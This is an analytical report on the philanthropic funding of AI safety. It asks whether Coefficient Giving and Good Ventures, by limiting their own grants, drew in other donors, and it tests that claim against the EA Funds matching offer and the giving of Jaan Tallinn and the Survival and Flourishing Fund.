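# Whether a dominant funder's restraint drew new philanthropists into AI safety

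## The dominant funder, its limits and the claim to be tested

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to make biological weapons. Philanthropy pays for a large part of this work. For about a decade, the largest philanthropic funder has been Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Together, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are the dominant funder of AI safety, though most of their money has gone to other causes, including global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research.

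Other donors now give substantial sums. They include the investor Jaan Tallinn, clients of the advisory group Longview Philanthropy, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and shareholders in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The question is whether the dominant funder's restraint drew these donors in or whether they would have come anyway. Restraint here means any way in which the funder gave less to AI safety than it could have.

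### Who recommends and who decides

Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the grantmaker to 2011, when Tuna and Moskovitz met GiveWell while setting up Good Ventures. GiveWell researches charities and recommends the most effective ones to individual donors. It kept recommending proven global health charities, while GiveWell Labs, a joint project with Good Ventures, looked for promising ways to give in any cause. The project began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013 and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. In 2017 it separated from GiveWell as a limited liability company, which gave it more freedom to fund work outside US charities. It had directed nearly $1 billion by late 2019 and more than $4 billion by mid-2025. Its communications director said it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures." The new name, Coefficient Giving, reflected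 a plan to serve many donors.

Coefficient Giving investigates possible grants and recommends which to make, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 that the organization is not a foundation and does not ultimately control how Tuna and Moskovitz distribute their money. How closely the couple supervise has varied. In the earliest days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna, but later they made many decisions on their own. By early 2024 Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved again, and Berger expected their views to shape some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. The couple also make the final decision on how to divide money among causes, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a 2018 post on allocating capital.

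Either staff or Good Ventures can therefore limit AI safety funding. Staff may fail to find a good grant, or may judge a grant too weak to recommend. If staff want to recommend a grant that Good Ventures does not want to make, they can recommend it to another donor.

### What share went to AI safety

No single set of figures covers the whole period. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an analysis of public grant records updated in January 2025, estimated Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million out of $2.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the grantmaker's own figures for technical safety, security and field-building from 2024 onward. These can be compared with the totals in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where Berger reported that giving rose by more than 50% to over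 $1 billion in 2025, which implies roughly $650 million in 2024.

| Period | AI safety | All causes | Share | Source of the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | $336 million | $2.8 billion | 12% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2023 | $46 million | over $750 million | about 6% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | about $650 million | about a quarter | Coefficient Giving |
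| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about a third | Coefficient Giving |

The apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 probably comes largely from a change in how funding was measured. Coefficient Giving's figures include field-building (training programs, scholarships and similar work), some of which ran through a separate program that also served other risks. Figures for single years are also unreliable, because the public records list a multi-year grant as one sum in the year it was awarded.

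Even so, growth was slow for most of the period and then fast. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an earlier analysis of the grants database, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals and found that they rose by about $9 million a year. On that trend, the total would have reached $105 million in 2025. Instead, technical safety research alone received $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024, and Coefficient Giving was on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026.

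### Why the share had a limit

The limit comes from a policy of worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among causes that rest on different moral and factual beliefs. Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when he was running the organization. Someone who gives chickens even 1% of the moral weight of humans may conclude that farm animal welfare beats almost every other cause, and someone who cares mainly about the long-term future may conclude the same about preventing global catastrophes. Karnofsky found several such outlooks plausible and did not want to commit the whole budget to one.

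Karnofsky also expected strongly diminishing returns. His rough intuition was that, for causes like AI safety, ten times the money would do only twice the good. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of its budget would do five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview would do ten units of good, while splitting it equally would do fourteen. On these assumptions, concentrating the budget does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for splitting fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

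Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over about a decade, could fund the best opportunities in AI safety. He added that spending on this scale would greatly improve the chances of attracting other funders, both private donors and governments. This prediction was part of the original case for a limited share, but he expected the spending to attract donors by building a field worth supporting. Under the restraint hypothesis, donors came because the dominant funder held money back. New donors would arrive later under either explanation, so their arrival alone cannot show which is right.

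The limit was partly a matter of timing. The 2018 post on allocating capital said that causes aimed at the long-term future, including AI safety, would probably receive at least half of available capital. It also said that giving would peak perhaps ten or more years later. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* says that staff were weighing larger budgets for near-term causes against holding money in reserve for long-term ones. A cause could thus have a small annual budget even if it was expected to receive much of the money eventually.

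The reasoning has since shifted. Coefficient Giving's current policy statement, *Worldview Diversification*, gives most weight to the idea that there may be no common scale for comparing moral outlooks, and treats diminishing returns as a secondary, practical reason. A limit based on diminishing returns should loosen as good AI safety grants become more plentiful. But if moral outlooks cannot be compared, global health and animal welfare should still get a share of the budget however good the AI grants become. In his 2025 letter, Berger still described "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds."

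### Four kinds of restraint

The most general kind of limit comes from dividing a budget between causes. It leaves some work unfunded that the dominant funder likes but cannot afford at its current standard, such as a larger budget for an existing grantee or a proposal that just misses the cut. If such limits drew in new donors, those donors should rank AI safety above the other causes in the portfolio. Their grants should be similar to the dominant funder's, often to the same organizations. There is no reason to expect these donors to have unusual politics or a taste for controversy.

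Excluded areas leave a different sort of gap. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as grants to some conservative groups working on AI policy. Good Ventures widened its exclusions in 2024, when it withdrew from several areas. If exclusions drew in new donors, those donors should have arrived soon after an exclusion became known, and they should be funding the excluded groups. They would probably have different political ties from Tuna and Moskovitz, or worry less about reputation. Coefficient Giving may have introduced them to the grantees.

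A cap on one donor's share of a grantee's income ties what that donor can give to what the grantee raises elsewhere. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have limited their support for GiveWell's running costs to 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). In AI safety, the limit often comes from the grantees, many of which want only a minority of their money from any single source. If a group will take no more than half its income from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere makes room for one more dollar from Good Ventures. Under a 20% cap, each outside dollar makes room for only 25 cents. Donors who respond to a cap can be expected to fund the same organizations as the dominant funder, and they are valuable partly because they are a different source of money. Coefficient Giving notes that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognizably European funders, and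 a right-of-center group from having right-of-center ones.

A staff shortage can slow a funder's spending even when it has the money and wants to spend it. Coefficient Giving conceded that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent fund with several donors, had been making grants in the meantime. Staff time was still the main constraint in 2026. Donors with their own grantmakers, who can judge proposals and pay quickly, are best placed to fill this gap. A billionaire who waits for Coefficient Giving's recommendations adds money but does little to relieve the staff shortage. The gap should shrink as Coefficient Giving hires more staff.

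More than one of these limits can apply to the same proposal. A small research group might go unfunded because no one had time to read its proposal, and its founder might then learn that Good Ventures would have declined it anyway. When a donor mentions only a funding gap, readers often cannot tell which limit caused it.

### The underfunding claim

The underfunding claim is that AI safety receives less money than it could use well, given the size of the risk. Coefficient Giving made this claim in October 2025, when it called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded," and it offered two main pieces of evidence. First, philanthropists spent an estimated $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving put at about 20 times the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2024. That ratio would put the AI safety figure at $450 million to $750 million. Second,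 Coefficient Giving says, from its experience advising donors, that it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

Neither figure settles the matter. The climate comparison shows that philanthropists have paid less attention to AI, but it is little evidence of what the next dollar for AI safety would achieve. The advising figure is more relevant because it concerns the use of additional money, but it comes from an organization that was trying to recruit donors. It also reflects Good Ventures' restraint, not just an overall scarcity of funding. An outside donor can support a group that Good Ventures will not fund, or give a dollar that allows another to be given under a cap, and both would be good value even in a well-funded field.

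The claim may also be truer of some years than others. Berger recalls in his letter that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held the field back in its early days. By early 2025, he wrote, the main obstacles to progress in technical safety were shortages of funding and talent, and no longer a shortage of useful lines of research. If that is right, holding back $10 million in 2016 left fewer useful funding opportunities open than holding back the same sum in 2024.

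### The causal claim, weak and strong

The weak form of the causal claim is that the dominant funder's restraint left funding opportunities that other donors took. The strong form is that without that restraint, those donors would not have entered the field or would have given much less.

A useful measure is the replacement rate, which is how many dollars other donors add because the dominant funder withheld one dollar. If the dominant funder withholds $10 million and others respond by giving $4 million more than they otherwise would have, the rate is 0.4. The weak claim can be true even if the rate is zero. A donor who had already decided to give $5 million to AI safety might give more of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped and less to groups it still supported. Restraint would then have changed where the money went without adding any. The strong claim requires a substantial rate,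 or at least that some major donors would otherwise have stayed out.

Coefficient Giving comes close to the weak claim in its appeal for more funders. It describes work that Good Ventures leaves open to others, and one case in which another fund was active before the dominant funder caught up, but it does not say that restraint brought those donors into the field. No funder or commentator is known to have made the strong claim outright, so this report treats it as a hypothesis.

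Other factors could also explain why new philanthropists entered AI safety. AI became far more prominent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the growth of AI companies has created new fortunes. The dominant funder has also been recruiting donors. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025, and by October of that year it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. A donor who came through that team may have entered the field because they were invited, and the funder's restraint may have affected only which projects they were offered.

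### Three tests

The same three tests apply to each donor. One is timing, or whether the donor started giving, or gave more, after the restraint began. If a donor was already giving as much beforehand, the restraint can't have caused that giving. But budget limits have existed since the early years, so nearly every donor came after them, and passing the test on that basis is weak evidence. The test is more informative for a change with a specific date, such as the 2024 withdrawals.

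Causation can also run the other way, with another donor's gift leading the dominant funder to give less. In an account posted in the comments on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, an anonymous grantee described seeking money from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and early 2023. During the talks, the project received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of the budgets under discussion, minus that $200,000. Someone comparing only the final sums could easily conclude that Tallinn's money had filled a gap left by Open Philanthropy, even though his money came first.

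The test of motive is whether the donor gives the restraint as a reason. The evidence is strongest when a donor cites a particular decision, such as Good Ventures' decision to stop funding an area. A remark that AI safety is neglected is weaker evidence, because general indifference to the field could explain it equally well. A donor's silence proves little, since many donors never explain their giving. Donors whom Coefficient Giving advises may be repeating the reasons its staff gave them.

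The test of destination is whether the money went to work that the dominant funder had declined. Caps complicate this test, because a donor may support an organization that Good Ventures also funds but cover the part of its budget that Good Ventures could not. That part counts as declined. Evidence of refusals is also harder to find than evidence of grants, since a grants database lists what a funder paid for. If a grant appears in another donor's records but not in Open Philanthropy's, Good Ventures may have rejected it, or staff may never have seen the proposal.

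Destination, meaning where a donor's money went, matters most for the weak claim, which requires only that the dominant funder left gaps and that other donors gave to work in them. The strong claim requires a donor to pass all three tests, and some reason to believe the donor would otherwise have stayed away or given much less.

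## What happens when a large donor holds back

The replacement rate depends on how donors react to one another. A gift crowds out other giving if it leads other donors to give less, and crowds it in if it leads them to give more. The restraint hypothesis holds only if Open Philanthropy's grants were crowding out other donors, who would have given more if the grants had been smaller. If the grants were crowding in other donors, restraint would have cost the field those donors' money as well.

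### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell and Good Ventures first faced this problem in global health. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014), Karnofsky imagined two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she no longer has a reason to give to that charity, and the same is true for Bob if he learns of Alice's plans. Each therefore has a reason to hide their intentions and wait for the other to pay. Karnofsky's ideal solution was for both to be honest and each pay half.

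Good Ventures faced a similar problem with thousands of small donors. It was giving GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than GiveWell expected all individual donors to give. Individuals give mostly in December, so Good Ventures could have waited until January and filled the remaining gaps. Every charity would have reached its target, but individuals would have had no say in how much each one received. Good Ventures instead announced its grants before December. GiveWell also avoided posting frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and planned to alert donors only when a charity was sure to raise as much as it could use well.

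A harder case came up that year when a large donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity should raise $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the gift toward its own target, the charity would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until GiveWell reached that target, the charity would have ended up with $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes. GiveWell therefore aimed to raise $500,000 less from everyone else, so the donor's $1 million increased the charity's income by only $500,000. The replacement rate was 0.5, meaning that GiveWell would have made up half of the $1 million if the donor had held it back.

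### Leaving half the gap

In 2015 Good Ventures could have filled all of the top charities' funding gaps by itself. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three ways of deciding how much to leave to others. Under "funging," Good Ventures would wait and fill whatever gaps other donors left, which would give individuals a reason to stop donating. Under matching, it would add a dollar for each dollar individuals gave, which would encourage them to give but make the size of its grants depend on their choices. Under splitting, it would pay a fixed share regardless of what others gave.

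GiveWell chose splitting. It recommended that Good Ventures give enough to fill all of the most valuable gaps ($24.9 million) or half of a wider set that would also suit individual donors, whichever was larger. This came to about $44.4 million and left individuals a similar amount to fill. The recommendation was within Good Ventures' budget limit for that year, which was 5% of its available capital. GiveWell kept the figure down because it was concerned about other donors' incentives.

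GiveWell feared that if Good Ventures became known for filling every good gap, other donors would avoid the causes it cared about, leaving "a much lower-than-optimal amount of total donor interest." It expected individuals to give the top charities tens of millions of dollars that year, and thought that amount could grow greatly. This prediction, which GiveWell gave as a reason to hold back, is close to the restraint hypothesis. But GiveWell also said that other donors' incentives matter less when a grant has no other likely supporters. AI safety had few large donors in 2015, so the argument for splitting was weaker there than in global health.

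The formula lasted only a year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) repeated the worry about deterring other donors and kept splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, but he recommended $50 million for the top charities on other grounds. He tentatively guessed that the last dollar Good Ventures ever gave would do more good than a gift to the top charities now, which was a reason to give them less. However, he did not want to cut their support abruptly because of a view that might change again.

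Splitting may also have protected small donors less than GiveWell hoped. Carl Shulman's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, points out that an unfilled gap can carry over to the next year. If a large funder pays half of the remaining gap each year and no new gaps open, an extra dollar from a small donor this year reduces the funder's gift by 50 cents next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on, until the reductions add up to the whole dollar. Donors who see only one year's figures would miss this.

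### Is crowding out a bad thing?

The writer Ben Hoffman thought Good Ventures should either fund the top charities fully or stop funding them. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, he objected that splitting the funding with other donors treated them as opponents before they had done anything uncooperative. He also thought an even split was unfair because Good Ventures was much richer, and put its fair share at more than 80%. His most serious charge was that partial funding misled donors. They would infer that Good Ventures rated the charities among its best options and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully, when Good Ventures had billions of dollars and could easily have done so.

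That criticism also applies to AI safety. Outsiders can't tell whether a large funder has left a gap on purpose or can't afford to fill it. Restraint can therefore attract money for a while, but donors who gave to fill a gap may feel deceived when they learn it was deliberate, which can damage trust and may lead them to give less later.

Others thought that crowding out could be useful. In a comment on the 2014 post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that Alice should fill the whole gap and Bob should support the next-best charity, which they would choose together. She acknowledged that this works only if the two have similar values. Hoffman went further in a series of posts, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*. He argued that a large funder that is very confident in a program should want to push small donors out of it, so that those donors could spend their time judging smaller or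 less certain programs.

Hoffman did see one reason to keep other donors involved, which is that their gifts are evidence of a project's value. If nobody else will pay for a project, its only funder may be overestimating it, much as the winner of an auction has often bid too much. He thought this evidence was weak in GiveWell's case, because most donors to its top charities were following GiveWell's advice. A donor with separate advisers would be a more useful check on the dominant funder's judgment.

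Hoffman was more worried about attention than money. He knew of several people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, who had put off investigating a giving opportunity because they thought Open Philanthropy was handling it. Often the opportunity was only on Open Philanthropy's to-do list, and no one had looked at it. A funder can deter others from work that it isn't funding itself. To bring donors in, it has to tell them what it has decided not to pursue, and Hoffman wanted Open Philanthropy to publish lists of the investigations it had dropped or not yet started.

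### What experiments on donors have found

In one well-known experiment, donors gave more when a larger share of the goal had already been raised. List and Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households to raise money for a new environmental policy center at the University of Central Florida. They split the appeal into several smaller campaigns and varied the seed money, the share of the goal already raised when the letters went out. Increasing seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold.

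This crowding in is evidence against restraint as a way to attract donors. But even the largest seed gift left a third of the goal unfunded, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a funder pays for everything, which was the case that worried GiveWell. A large gift that leaves a visible gap may attract more money than either a small gift or a complete one.

How a large donor uses the money also affects how much others give. In a mailing to people who attended the Bavarian State Opera, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found that recipients gave more when the letter simply announced a large lead gift than when the opera used the gift to match donations.

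Charities react to large grants too. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied government grants to charities and found that the grants reduced private donations, mainly because the charities cut back on fundraising. If AI safety groups behave the same way, a group that Open Philanthropy turns down will put more effort into finding other donors. Those donors may never learn of the refusal, so they wouldn't name Open Philanthropy's restraint as a reason for giving, even though it would have led to their gifts.

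Billionaires giving to a young field may not behave like small donors to ordinary charities. The Florida households were deciding whether to send money to a familiar kind of institution with a clear goal. Someone with a billion dollars who was considering AI safety in 2018 first had to decide whether the risk was real, and then find groups able to use large sums. A donor that rich can fill a whole funding gap alone, or call the other main funder and agree on a split. Donors of this size are also so few that one person's decision can matter more than any average effect.

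*A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, by Levin, Levitt and List, studies people more like the donors in question. It reports a field experiment on more than 5,000 wealthy potential donors to the University of Chicago's business school. The appeals changed how much people gave but not whether they gave, and the effect often came after a long delay. Donors responded to signs of a program's quality but relatively little to the price of giving, which a match lowers. If wealthy AI safety donors are similar, a grant from a respected funder might attract them more than a funding gap or a match would. The comparison is loose because people a business school asks for money usually have some tie to it already, whereas many new philanthropists had no connection to AI safety.

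### Working out the replacement rate

If the dominant funder withholds $100 million from AI safety and other donors add $30 million in response, the replacement rate is 0.3 and the field loses $70 million. Restraint enlarges the field only if the rate exceeds 1. The rate is negative if the funder's money would have attracted other donations, as seed money did in Florida. If the $100 million would have attracted another $20 million, the field loses $120 million.

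Restraint can draw in new donors and still leave AI safety with less money. Charity as a whole may lose nothing, because the dominant funder can spend the $100 million it holds back on global health or keep it to give later. If the other donors would otherwise have kept the $30 million they gave, total giving across all causes eventually rises by that amount. Someone who values every cause equally might approve of this outcome, but not someone who thinks AI safety is the best use of money.

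Delay makes the result worse if early money is worth more. Suppose the other donors take three years to respond. Even at a rate of 1, the field goes without $100 million for those three years, during which researchers may take other jobs and organizations may close. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that money for AI safety loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. A dollar that arrives three years late is then worth about 51 cents now.

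| Replacement rate | Others add | Gain or loss if they give at once | Gain or loss if they give three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $30 million | -$70 million | -$85 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $0 | -$49 million |
| 2 | $200 million | +$100 million | +$2 million |

If money becomes 20% less useful each year, restraint with a three-year delay breaks even only when other donors add nearly two dollars for each dollar withheld. If money instead became 10% more useful each year, because the field had more good projects to fund, about 75 cents would be enough. Berger's account of the early field, in which talent and clear strategy were scarcer than money, makes the second assumption more plausible for 2016 than for 2024.

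The dominant funder may also give the withheld money to AI safety after three years. If other donors had added $30 million by then, the field would receive $130 million instead of $100 million at the start. If money lost 20% of its value each year, the $130 million would be worth about $67 million in today's terms. If money instead became 10% more useful each year, waiting would be worth much more than giving the $100 million at the start.

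### The EA Funds match

In 2023 Open Philanthropy made EA Funds an offer designed partly to bring in other donors. EA Funds pools donations and makes mostly small grants. Its Long-Term Future Fund supports work on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, and its EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism movement. Linch Zhang (2023), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of that fund's money and 84% of the EA Infrastructure Fund's.

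In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match, adding $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. In an explanation published by EA Funds, Claire Zabel, who ran the Open Philanthropy program that worked with the funds, said she wanted them to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion and to have time to find other supporters. Zhang added that under fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Under the match, it would give two dollars more until it reached the limit. A grantee can create a similar effect by capping any one funder's share of its funding.

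Good Ventures had offered a match before, of up to $5 million for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities* (2013), Karnofsky reported that he and his co-founder Elie Hassenfeld had recommended against that match, while Berger had recommended it. Shulman commented that a match should aim at new donors, since committed ones would give anyway. The 2023 match excluded the largest existing donors, including anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism or related causes. Zabel thought matching their gifts would make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. Smaller donors who had given before were still eligible.

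EA Funds had expected donors to give the Long-Term Future Fund about $720,000 over the six months and the EA Infrastructure Fund about $402,000. Each fund needed $1.75 million in donations to claim the full match. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) had reached that figure by December 21, more than a month before the deadline. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) reported that about $1 million of its donations had qualified, which brought in about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and left $1.5 million unclaimed.

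Together, the two funds received about $2.75 million in matched donations, roughly $1.6 million more than EA Funds had forecast. Open Philanthropy paid about $5.5 million, so donors gave around 30 cents more than forecast for each dollar it spent. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have used this money for other grants in the same broad area, so its share added no new money to the field.

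The match probably didn't cause all of the extra giving. EA Funds based its forecast on a few slow months, and its managers also ran a public appeal that described an unusually severe shortage of money. Donations normally rise in December, but that cannot explain the whole increase because the Long-Term Future Fund already had about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises by mid-September. Some donors may also have moved money from other AI safety groups. None of the three accounts gives the number of first-time donors.

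It is also unclear how much Open Philanthropy was holding back. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12 million in 2022. If its income was about the same, Open Philanthropy's 40% came to roughly $2.4 million per half-year, less than the $3.5 million it paid under the match. In that case, the match put a condition on the money without reducing it. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid out $13 million in 2022, so by the same reasoning Open Philanthropy had been giving it about $5.5 million per half-year, and the match cut this to $2 million. Other donors gave the fund about $600,000 more than forecast, a replacement rate of roughly 0.17. This estimate is crude, since 2022 may not have been a typical year, but it is far below 1.

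The Long-Term Future Fund used the extra money. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund was able to lower its standard for grants, which had peaked around September 2023. It still wanted institutional funders and larger individual donors for steadier income. The fund has since closed because its managers chose to step back. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a new Transformative AI Fund with a different leader has taken up much of the same work.

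## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian engineer and investor who helped create Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about that threat than any other technology investor. He was funding AI safety years before ChatGPT made it a popular cause, so his case shows whether a dominant funder's restraint drew in donors while the field was still small.

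### An interest older than the dominant funder

Tallinn became involved too early for a dominant funder's restraint to explain it. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the interviewer said Tallinn had first got involved eight years earlier, or in about 2010. The project that became Open Philanthropy began exploring global catastrophic risks only in 2013.

His first gifts are less well documented. By autumn 2018 he was funding grants to individuals through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy was already a large funder of AI safety. The limits on its giving can't have caused his interest, but they could have affected how much he gave later and to whom.

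Asked why a European gave so much in the United States, Tallinn (2025) said the options were better there. He said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford, so he found collaborators in the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy drew on much the same community, so the two funders could end up supporting the same groups without either reacting to the other.

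### From recommenders' opinions to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI that Tallinn had originally donated. BERI wanted to hand its grantmaking to others, and its co-founder Andrew Critch set up the new fund with Tallinn's support. The fund mainly collects applications, has outside evaluators assess them, and recommends grants for Tallinn and sometimes other donors to make.

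Applicants first seek a speculation grant, a quick award from one of several people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. An award guarantees that the proposal will be eligible for the next full round. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), Aaronson reported that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute this way.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the S-process, short for "simulation process," which full rounds use. Evaluators, called recommenders, enter a curve for each applicant showing how much they value each additional dollar it might receive. They discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn enters curves showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. The software simulates many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders and turns the results into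 proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

A simplified example shows why this differs from a vote. Suppose Tallinn has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns directing $100,000 to either a research lab or a campaign group, and they value each successive $100,000 as follows.

| Recommender and applicant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
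| Ana, lab | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ana, campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, lab | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, campaign | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. Ben values a second $100,000 for the lab at 3 and a first $100,000 for the campaign at 6, so he chooses the campaign. Ana chooses the lab again. Ben values a third $100,000 for the lab at 2 and a second for the campaign at 5, so he chooses the campaign again. The lab and the campaign each get $200,000.

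If the software had averaged the two sets of scores, the lab would have received everything, because even its fourth $100,000 would have averaged 4 and the campaign's first only 3. If Tallinn had trusted Ana more and let her direct $300,000, the campaign would still have received $100,000 from Ben.

One enthusiastic recommender can win money for a group the others would not fund. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI. All but $46,000 of that came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel focused on protecting liberty from concentrated power. The six on the Main Track recommended the rest, but two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and may have stayed out of the decision.

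The S-process would probably have produced different grants from Open Philanthropy's even if Good Ventures had set no limits. It has also influenced later efforts to bring donors together, including Lightcone Commons, a platform whose creators had worked with the fund's sister company.

### Did Tallinn give more when the dominant funder held back?

The totals below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later notices. They include some money from other donors.

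| Year | Total for the fund's grant rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026, main round only | $63.6 million |

The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program with its own recommenders. The fund said Tallinn was the largest donor to both. About $9.7 million of the 2025 figure is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the grantees raise enough money elsewhere.

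The rising price of ether, a cryptocurrency, explains much of the growth more simply than restraint does. In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether.

Tallinn made $4.3 million in grants in 2020, about twice his minimum, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021). His minimum for 2021 was $14.4 million, and he made $22 million in grants (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, 2022). By 2024 the minimum had reached $42 million, and he gave $51 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, 2025). His minimum rose about twentyfold in four years under a formula that did not depend on other funders.

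Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 provide a sharper test of the restraint hypothesis. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds shrank that year, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Tallinn also gives outside the rounds and grants announced late in one year may be paid in the next. His overall giving is better evidence. He exceeded his minimum by about 20% in 2024, compared with about 50% in 2021 and 100% in 2020. If the withdrawals had prompted him to give more, the margin should have been unusually large. The comparison can't rule out a response that began in 2025, after the pledge had ended.

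The dominant funder has recently given more. If Tallinn had been making up for its restraint, he should have given less as it grew. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, up to $28 million of it in the main round. The main round came to $63.6 million, and the published grants list Dustin Moskovitz alongside Tallinn. The individual grants add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, including roughly $9 million in matching pledges.

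Tallinn provided nearly all of the money in the 2025 round, even though Coefficient Giving was on course to roughly triple its AI safety commitments in 2026. This suggests, but does not prove, that the replacement rate is near zero, at least in the short run. Tallinn may have become richer or found more projects worth funding, and either could have hidden a tendency to pull back.

One possible sign of displacement is that the 2026 plan set aside $6 million to $12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement (technologies that improve people's bodies and minds). A donor who thought AI safety had become well funded might well branch out this way. But the fund gave other reasons, saying that it wanted to support causes that had rarely won money in earlier rounds and linking all three to a compassionate future. The plan also estimated more for the main round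 than the $10 million to $20 million forecast for 2025, so the new causes did not visibly take money from AI safety.

### What Tallinn wants to fund

Tallinn gives the fund's recommenders a list of priorities, though they may recommend work outside it. He favors direct limits on AI development, such as certifying data centers, capping the speed of development, making developers legally liable for harm and building a global off-switch. In 2024 the fund ran a separate $4.1 million round for hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices built into AI chips that could help enforce rules on how people use the chips.

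Good Ventures has put much of its AI safety money into research. Tallinn also funds research, but he has been more willing to back campaigners for strict limits on AI. In 2026 he gave about $1 million to PauseAI Global, which calls for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. He has also supported groups on the political right. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, received $777,000 in 2025, and the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative group, received $295,000 in 2026.

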